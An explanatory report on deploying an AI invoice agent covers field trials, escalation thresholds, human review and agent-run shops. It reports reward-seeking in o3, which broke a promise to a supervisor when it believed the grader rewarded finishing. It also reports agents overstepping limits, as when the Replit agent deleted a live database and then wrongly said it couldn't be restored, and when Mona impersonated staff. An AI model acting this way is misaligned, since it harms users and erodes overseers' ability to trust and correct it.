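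The lender earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Coots and colleagues built their own risk model from the same data. It overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, which suggests that the lender charged women too much for their risk. Adding gender and race to the model would correct the errors, but US fair lending law forbids it. The lender had estimated borrowers' race and gender from their names, because lenders are not allowed to collect that information.

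Measuring error rates for small groups requires a larger trial. If small suppliers account for a tenth of disputes, a trial with 10,800 cases per arm includes only about 1,080 of their cases in each arm. That is barely enough to detect a doubling of the error rate on those cases from 2% to 4%.

### What field trials have found

In the largest recent trial in hiring, an AI gathered information for decisions that human recruiters made. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed 40,103 of the applicants, human recruiters interviewed 13,557, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

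In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received job offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%, or about one more offer per hundred applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. These figures include everyone assigned to the AI, even the 5% who ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it and the 7% whose calls had technical problems. Most of the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do no better than they did.

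The recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, and they gave AI-led interviews higher scores than human-led ones. Some of the extra offers may therefore reflect more lenient scoring. But if recruiters had lowered their standards, the new hires should have been less productive, and the revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports no fall in their productivity. The transcripts show that the AI covered more of the required topics, which could instead explain the extra offers. The trial is good evidence that an AI can conduct a structured interview for an entry-level job, but it doesn't show that an AI can choose whom to hire.

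Letting applicants choose between the AI and a person would have been a poor substitute for random assignment. When they had the choice, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a person. A company that compared the two groups would have underrated the AI.

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-led video interviews with ordinary CV screening in a trial with about 37,000 applicants for junior software jobs. Of the people selected through the AI process, 54% passed a final interview with a human, compared with 34% of those selected from their CVs. The AI process tended to favour younger applicants with fewer credentials, so an employer using it should check error rates by age.

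Few published trials let the AI's decision take effect. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a lending experiment in which people made the final decisions, as they will in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a planned lending trial at a bank. Randomised trials of automated insurance claims or pricing are particularly hard to find.

The clearest comparison is an older study of a predictive model. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied 140,000 car-loan applications that a lender had randomly assigned to human or automated underwriting. The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. In the journal version, they add that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. This contradicts the common assumption that people should always take the hard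 cases. However, the results are for profit per loan. A lender should also compare profit per application, because an underwriter can raise average profit per loan by approving only the safest borrowers.

Two trials in debt collection show that an AI system's performance depends on the exact task. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024) describes a Dutch agency that randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups. An algorithm decided whom to call in one group and collection officers decided in the other, while the same human callers made all the calls. The algorithm's group repaid more, with fewer calls. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that made the calls itself, and it was much less effective than human callers. Having people take over the calls after six days closed much of the gap. Even so, a year later the borrowers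 whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones, which a two-week trial would not have shown.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a customer service trial on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled their standard chats, while 345 others worked without it. The workers could take over at any time, and the agent finished only 35% of its chats alone. Standard chats became 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. But customers' ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale.

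The average rating across all chats hardly moved, because standard chats made up less than 6% of the total. Ratings for the other chats rose slightly, probably because the workers had more time for them. Alibaba extended the agent to all workers the day after the trial ended, which left it without a comparison group. It used repeat contacts within seven days to judge whether a problem had been solved, so it couldn't yet have had complete figures for the trial's final week.

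*When AI Decides*, by Fang, Yuan and Zhang, reports an even larger trial, run with an online retail platform on nearly one million of its customers. Some received an AI-generated offer of a partial refund and could keep the goods, while the others had to send them back for a full refund. The two groups differed in both the refund policy and the decision-maker, so if the first group was happier, the reason might be the AI's judgement or not having to return the goods. A third group, in which staff made the same kind of offer, would separate the two effects.

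### Whether trial behaviour carries over to real work

Many tests of customer-service agents use another AI model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong than the people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so they could hide the group differences a company needs to find. An agent that does well with simulated suppliers is ready for a trial with real ones, but not for authority over their payments.

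The agent itself may also behave differently in a test. Developers train many models by having an automated grader score their answers. A model can learn to do what the developer wants, or it can learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as both lead to the same behavior, nobody can tell by watching the model which one it has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Then they gave the copies a coding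 task that a model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted, which shows that ordinary training can produce a model whose good behaviour depends on what it expects will be rewarded. Such a model might follow the payment rules throughout a trial and ignore them once it concluded that nobody was scoring it. The result doesn't show that any particular invoice agent behaves this way, because neither version was for sale and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Some models also say in their output that they are being tested, and Williams and colleagues found that this happened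 far more often with traditional test prompts than with replays of ordinary conversations.

For this reason, a trial should consist of ordinary work wherever possible. The agent should receive real disputes in their usual order, with the same software and instructions it will have later. The instructions shouldn't mention a trial or list the scoring criteria, and a held payment should look to the agent like any other scheduled payment. The company still needs invented hard cases to test for rare dangers, but it should mix them in with routine ones and report their results separately.

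The comparison should continue after launch. The company can keep sending a random 5% of cases to clerks. At 20,000 cases a year, that is 1,000 cases and about $18,000 in lost savings. The company could detect only a large difference from so few cases, but the work would also keep the clerks in practice. Without such a group, a lender can't easily tell whether defaults are rising because its model has got worse or because everyone is short of money. Khoei compared automated and human underwriting of car loans during the covid pandemic and found that the automated decisions deteriorated substantially relative to the human ones, especially for riskier borrowers. In the earlier randomised trial, software had its greatest advantage on loans to those borrowers.

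## Sending hard cases to people and checking that review works

If a company sends clerks a random 5% of cases to keep comparing their decisions with the AI's, the clerks will see only about 5% of the AI's errors. To prevent more errors with the same staff, the company has to send them the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong.

In selective automation, software scores each case for confidence or risk, and the AI decides only the cases whose scores meet a threshold. It escalates the rest to a person. A stricter threshold usually leaves fewer errors among the automated decisions but gives people more work.

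### The trade between automation and errors

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured this trade-off for a small open model from Google. They trained an add-on that reads the model's internal state after each answer and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. They tested it on 10,705 questions, nearly all of which asked the model to find an answer in a passage. The model answered 81% correctly. The error counts below are calculated from the accuracy targets.

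| Accuracy required of automated answers | Share automated | Wrong answers that take effect, per 1,000 | Answers for people to review, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 100% | 190 | 0 |
| 90% | 85.5% | 86 | 145 |
| 95% | 62.1% | 31 | 379 |
| 97% | 38.2% | 11 | 618 |

Each further improvement requires more reviews per error prevented. Raising the target from 90% to 95% takes about four extra reviews for every wrong answer stopped before it takes effect, while raising it from 95% to 97% takes about twelve. The score picks out hard cases, since 43% of the answers sent for review at the 95% target were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

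A stricter threshold can also greatly reduce the number of decisions an agent makes alone while preventing almost no errors. In an experiment reported in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 cut the share of decisions the agent made alone from 69% to 44%. But at 0.5, only one of its 251 autonomous decisions had been invalid, and that mistake was recoverable.

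The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an AI should decide alone when its chance of being right is at least:

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

If a review costs $20 and an error costs $8,000, the threshold is 99.75%. If an error costs $100, it is only 80%.

This formula assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Lonkar's rule for document checks is more realistic because it adds the reviewer's error rate. Clerks who are wrong in 0.4% of all cases may be wrong in 5% of the difficult ones. In that case, the company should escalate a difficult $8,000 dispute only when the AI's chance of error is above 5.25%, because below that the review saves less on average than the $20 it costs.

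A single threshold for every case also ignores how much is at stake. If an agent is 99% likely to be right about each of two disputes, one worth $200 and the other $50,000, the expected losses are $2 and $500, and only the second justifies a $20 review. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes multiplying the chance of error by the severity of its impact. He adds a separate limit on impact, so that the largest decisions are never automated, however confident the agent is. He has tested the rule only on synthetic decisions, but a company can easily apply it to invoices because it knows the amount in dispute.

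### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that allowed 0.5% errors on old cases may allow more on new ones, partly because the company chose it for doing well on the old ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that corrects for this. For selective automation it works as follows:

1. Collect n old cases with known answers that nobody used to build the system or its score.
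2. For each possible threshold, count the cases that the AI would have decided alone and got wrong.
3. Add one to the count and divide by n + 1.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which the result is no higher than the chosen limit, α.

The rule is therefore:

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra one in the error count allows for the next case being an error. With 2,000 old cases and a limit of 0.5%, the company needs a threshold at which the AI would have made no more than nine errors. With only 150 old cases, the calculated error rate is 1/151, or 0.66%, even if the AI made no errors, so every case has to go to a person. The company needs at least 199 old cases before the AI can decide anything under this limit.

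The method guarantees that the chance of the AI deciding the next case alone and getting it wrong is at most α, averaged over all the samples of old cases the company might have drawn. An unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too low. The chance is also measured across all cases, including those that people decide, so if the AI decides 60% of cases, an α of 0.5% allows an error rate of about 0.83% among its own decisions.

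Managers usually want a limit on the error rate among the cases the AI decides, which is harder to guarantee because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose the AI decides 500 cases and gets five wrong, an error rate of 1%. If a stricter threshold removes 100 cases it had decided correctly, five errors remain among 400 cases, and the rate rises to 1.25%. The original proof doesn't apply to this rate because it requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss.

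*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) repairs the guarantee by adding an allowance for how unstable the threshold is. The company ranks the old cases by score, leaves out one case at a time, and counts how many places the threshold moves. K is the largest such move. For small values of α, the allowance is about 2K/(n + 1), using the average K over many samples. With 2,000 cases and an average K of five, the allowance is 0.5 percentage points, so a threshold chosen for a 0.5% error rate would guarantee only that the rate is at most about 1%. A score that ranks cases well should keep K small.

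Both versions assume that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. This assumption fails if suppliers learn to exploit the agent, if the company enters a new market or if a vendor changes the model. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) proposes a version for data that break the assumption, but a company can't use old invoices to determine how often an agent will miss a fraud that nobody has tried yet.

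A threshold can be much less reliable on unfamiliar cases. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their add-on to six new sets of questions, a threshold that had given 95% accuracy gave only 88%. Even after they used the answers to the new questions to choose a new threshold, the model could automate 20.7% of them at 95% accuracy, about a third of the earlier share. This was partly because the new questions were harder for the model, which got 65% of them right.

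Related cases also cause trouble, as when the company counted clean invoices from only 40 suppliers. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that decide whether agents have completed their tasks. On one set of web tasks, agents had attempted each task several times. According to a standard calculation, 98% automation would have at most a 5% chance of exceeding a 20% error limit. When the researchers redrew the tasks at random, the error rate exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time.

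The paper's solution is to resample whole tasks when choosing the threshold, and an invoice team could do the same with whole suppliers. The method is an approximation, but it still worked in simulations with as few as 20 tasks. Methods with stricter guarantees for related cases allowed no automation on any of the seven real datasets.

### Why stated confidence can mislead

The easiest score to get is the AI's own statement of how confident it is. Alves and Vermeersch also tested this score and found that, on average, it matched the model's accuracy as closely as any other method they tried. But the model used only eight different values across 10,705 answers, and it often gave wrong answers the same confidence as right ones. No confidence threshold reached even 90% accuracy, so none of the work could be automated using this score.

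The model was far smaller than those most companies use, and a better one may detect more of its own mistakes. But much larger models showed a similar weakness in the Princeton reliability tests, where their confidence often failed to separate successes from failures. Instead of relying on the model's confidence, a company can train a separate score on its own graded cases. Reading a model's internal state requires access that vendors of closed models may not give, but Alves and Vermeersch also trained scores on the text of questions and answers alone. At the 95% target, these text-only scores automated 9% to 23% of the answers.

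Models also differ in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was for each case. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini acted alone more often than not once that accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, also from OpenAI, did so only above about 91%. Two other models tended to escalate however accurate the rule was.

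In 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition, models without the accuracy statement acted as if they were more accurate than they were. Averages hid some of the worst errors. On average, GPT-5-mini's behaviour implied an accuracy of 80%, close to its true 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

Telling GPT-5-mini the cost of an error and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct choices about escalation from 65% to 87%. Another model, trained on worked examples of the cost calculation, made almost no mistakes, but only when the prompt stated how accurate the model was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made up its own, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. A company is safer enforcing the escalation threshold in its payment software, using a score the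 company has tested, than letting the agent decide when to escalate.

Many models also guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often they do this on factual questions in areas such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, answered partially or refused to answer. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

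These rates leave out the questions a model answers correctly, so they aren't overall error rates. If an agent can answer 95% of questions correctly, guessing on 59% of the rest makes about 3% of its responses wrong, and guessing on 4% makes only 0.2% wrong. The test also measures recall of facts, while an invoice agent works from documents. A company can run its own version by removing the delivery note from some old files and counting how often the agent pays or refuses instead of escalating.

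### The staff it takes and the errors it removes

A company that handles 10,000 cases a day and escalates 5% of them sends 500 a day to people. At six minutes each, those cases take 50 hours to review, which is a full day's work for about eight people, allowing for breaks and meetings.

Suppose the escalated cases contain 40% of the AI's errors, and reviewers catch 60% of those. Review then removes 0.40 × 0.60, or 24%, of all errors. Out of every 100 errors, 60 never reach a reviewer, and reviewers correct 24 of the other 40 and miss 16.

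Even perfect reviewers could remove only 40% of the errors, so the company may gain more from a better score than from better reviewers. The other rows in this table are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Review time per day | Share of errors that reach reviewers | Share of those that reviewers catch | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 hours | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| More careful reviewers | 50 hours | 40% | 90% | 36% |
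| Better score | 50 hours | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Twice as many escalations | 100 hours | 55% | 60% | 33% |

Reviewers can also change correct answers to wrong ones. Of the 500 escalated cases, the AI would have got 460 right. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of these, they add about nine errors, and review removes only a net 15% of errors. If they wrongly change more than about 5%, the company would be better off without review.

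Six minutes may be too little if clerks take longer to disagree than to agree. For example, if a quarter of the escalated invoices need a 20-minute call to the warehouse, the daily review time rises from 50 hours to 79. If the company has budgeted for only 50, its clerks have a reason to skip the calls.

The number of escalations can also jump. If suppliers adopt a new invoice format and the AI becomes unsure about 15% of cases, reviewers receive 1,500 a day. A company with staff for 500 must either let the backlog grow by 1,000 cases a day or cut the time per case to two minutes. Lonkar therefore treats review capacity as a condition of automation, alongside the limits on errors. A company should also make sure that cases stay in the queue until someone reviews them, because software that pays automatically after a day would remove the safeguard when the AI is least sure.

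Staff have to check some of the cases the AI decided alone to find out what share of errors the score misses. In the example, about 0.6% of those decisions are wrong. Checking a random 100 a day would take ten hours each day and find about 13 errors a month, enough to show over several months whether the 40% estimate is roughly right.

### Trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system. It can lead a clerk to approve a payment on the agent's recommendation even though the delivery note contradicts it, or to miss a forged invoice because the agent didn't flag it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the images correctly when the suggestions were correct,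 but 20% when they were wrong. For the most experienced group, the figure fell from 82% to 45%.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters.

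Automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur in the same office. After an AI agent pays a stranger $30,000, clerks may reject its correct answers about new suppliers for months while still approving everything else. A company therefore needs to measure both the share of errors that reviewers catch, which automation bias lowers, and the share of correct answers that they overturn, which algorithm aversion raises.

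### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the early evidence, statistically combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating content.

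Whether people and AI did better together depended on who was better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task can probably tell more easily when the AI is wrong.

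In the meta-analysis, people did better with AI advice than alone, so it does not show that human review is useless. In most of the experiments, people made every decision with the AI's advice. Few experiments divided the cases between people and the AI, as selective automation does. The experiments also predate the models that companies now use, so they are better evidence of how people handle advice than of how good the advice is today.

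Later studies have found similar problems. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through medical cases. These doctors scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it made little use of a tool that was better at the task than they were.

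Dividing the cases between the AI and people seems to work better. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions in the uncertain cases brought almost no further benefit.

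MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in more than 100,000 women, tested a cautious form of the same idea. In one group, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening in the AI group detected 29% more cancers and required 44% less reading. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from sorting the cases. A radiologist still read every image, so the result is weaker evidence for letting an AI decide the easy cases alone.

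### The case against relying on oversight

Some laws and company policies require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people are mostly unable to do the required oversight. As a result, he argued, the policies make it seem acceptable to use faulty algorithms, because everyone can point to a person who is supposed to catch the mistakes.

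The second flaw applies to businesses too. A vendor can sell an agent that often underpays small suppliers and answer complaints by saying that the customer's staff make the final decisions. The customer can answer that a clerk approved each payment. Neither company has to fix the agent, and the clerk gets the blame despite having only six minutes for the review and no authority to change the agent. Without the clerk's review, somebody might have refused to use the agent at all.

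Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. He doesn't conclude that organisations should remove people and let the algorithms run. His requirements would also suit a company. In the staffing example, the company could claim a 24% reduction in errors only after measuring the 40% and the 60%, and it would still have to show that the remaining 76% of errors were acceptable.

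Some evidence suggests that people can meet this standard. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to display some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could consult other records and what the caller had said, but a clerk who sees only an agent's summary of a dispute has much less to check that summary against.

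### What makes review work better

**Seeded errors.** A company can test its reviewers by planting errors among real cases, much as airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 50% and 70% of all errors of that kind. Planting ten a day would reach 100 in two working weeks and take an hour of review time a day. The planted cases should resemble the agent's real mistakes, and the payment software must stop any that a reviewer approves.

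Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Escalation may have a similar advantage over checking everything, because errors are more common among escalated cases. In the staffing example, 8% of cases in the review queue contain an error, compared with 1% of all cases.

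**Independent first judgments.** A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer can't copy it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think first, including one in which they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice but didn't eliminate it, and people liked them less. For escalated invoices, the clerk could decide from the original documents. The software would then show the agent's answer and send any disagreement to a second clerk. If showing the AI's predictions in uncertain cases helps as little as it did in the fact-checking experiment, the company loses almost nothing by hiding them at first.

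**Time per case.** *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that giving people more time made them less likely to stick with an AI's wrong suggestion. At six minutes per case, a reviewer can handle about 60 cases in six hours of review. The company should limit the number of cases per reviewer and let the rest wait. Even then, a reviewer who takes the full six minutes may not have read the case carefully.

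**Authority to refuse.** Reviewers need to be able to reject a payment, ask for a missing document or pass the case to someone more senior, without missing a target for cases completed. Lonkar proposes that the review policy list the permitted actions, including declining to decide. The Allegheny study suggests that people will use such authority even when it takes extra effort, but it didn't compare workers who had the authority with workers who lacked it, so the direct evidence for giving it to reviewers is weaker than the evidence for independent judgments or extra time.

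Lonkar also proposes measurements for reviewers, though his paper is theoretical and he hasn't tried them. The table adapts five of them to the invoice team.

| Measurement | How to get it | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI errors that reviewers accept | Planted errors | Automation bias, too little time or missing documents |
| Share of correct answers that reviewers change | Planted cases with correct answers | Algorithm aversion or unclear rules |
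| Agreement between reviewers | Two clerks decide the same cases separately | The contract or policy allows more than one reading |
| Time per case | Software logs, with agreements and disagreements counted separately | Staffing that makes disagreement too costly |
| Share of cases left unresolved | The queue at the end of each week | A threshold that sends people more work than they can do |

If reviewers catch only a tenth of the planted errors, adding another approval step won't help much. The company should first give them any documents they lack, more time or fewer cases, then test them again. Until they pass, the company should judge the AI as if nobody were reviewing its decisions, and automate only the cases in which the AI's error rate is low enough.

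## Limiting authority, watching for trouble and taking authority back

Tests and reviewers will miss some failures, and how much damage those failures do depends on what the AI system can do. Since 2025, a few experimenters have given AI agents real money and let them run small businesses. Their results show what can go wrong when an agent can spend, make promises and manage staff.

### Shops, a café and a market run by agents

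In early 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff.

The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius sold metal cubes below cost because it hadn't researched the price, and that for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave discounts to people who asked. When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

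Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent now had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the most useful changes, but it had changed the model, tools and instructions together. Customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

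Claudius was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also offered someone a job as a security guard at less than California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire.

Andon Labs found similar problems elsewhere. By August 2025 it had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), no agent had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

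In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months about $60,000 was left, and that the shop had taken in about $20,000 and spent about as much on the AI model alone. (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says Luna was "down $62,000" after four months, but that figure may be the amount left rather than the amount lost.) Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close.

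Luna also recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy soon after the shop opened, but then lost track of it. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs eventually told Luna, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab's questions pointed towards that answer, so the episode is weak evidence of what Luna would have done alone. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs called it "a single event" and acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act.

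Andon Labs also has an agent, Mona, running a Stockholm café that opened in April 2026. The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks (PYMNTS (2026), in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*). Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, placed ten orders with another supplier in 48 hours, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. An Andon Labs employee blamed the excess orders on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. She said that once old orders dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take them into account (Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). In November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI model cost at least as much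 as the café took in (Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

Agents did better at small private sales. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded belongings for 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025, and nobody approved individual deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. If a company's agent negotiates badly, the company may therefore hear no complaints from the people the agent represents.

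### What these experiments can establish

Each experiment shows that a particular failure can happen with a particular model and set of tools. That is enough to justify a simple precaution, such as blocking a second order to the same supplier on the same day. But none of the experiments gives a failure rate. Luna excused 27 late arrivals, for example, but that figure means little unless we also know how many decisions Luna made and how many were good.

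Neither the shop nor the café has a comparison business with the same site and budget but a human manager. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Market's rent is $7,500 a month. That comes to $37,500 over five months, which the shop's revenue wouldn't have covered even if the AI had been free, so a human manager might also have lost money there.

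Publicity probably makes the agents look worse than they are. Anthropic's staff deliberately tried to trick Claudius, and journalists repeat the funniest mistakes. But people at Andon Labs stepped in several times when Luna failed to follow labour rules. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that one of Luna's employees told IEEE Spectrum he was almost running the store himself while an AI held a checklist. Without such help, the results might have been worse. Andon Labs has a commercial interest in the attention, because in September 2026 it began offering other companies the platform it uses to run its businesses.

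The question remains open for newer models. In a test that began on November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The results page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists one business that had made four sales and lost $177. Most new businesses run by people would probably also lose money in their first three days. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, without selling anything. A company that judges an agent only by its losses may likewise favour one that does almost nothing.

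In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He reported that the agent deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

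### Controls outside the model

Lemkin had given the agent an instruction, but the agent still had permission to delete the data. Replit fixed this by changing what the agent could access. The food manufacturer can do the same for its invoice agent.

| Control | How it works for the invoice agent | A failure it could have prevented or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can read invoices and delivery notes, but has no login for payroll or supplier bank details | The Replit deletion |
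| Caps on money and number | The payment software refuses payments above a set amount, and a second payment on the same dispute | Mona's ten orders in 48 hours |
| Limits on promises | The agent can't grant credit, offer discounts or agree contracts | The $50,000 of store credit |
| Separate proposal and release | The agent proposes a payment, and other software or a person releases it | The payments to an account that Claudius had invented |
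| Reversible actions | The company holds payments for 48 hours and keeps backups that the agent can't alter | The Replit deletion |
| A stop control | Any authorised person can freeze the agent's payments | The sale of further credit after the first bad deal |

The company should start the agent with no permissions and add only those its task requires. Luna once posted an employee's salary in a public channel. An agent that plans shifts needs to know who is available, but probably not what anyone earns.

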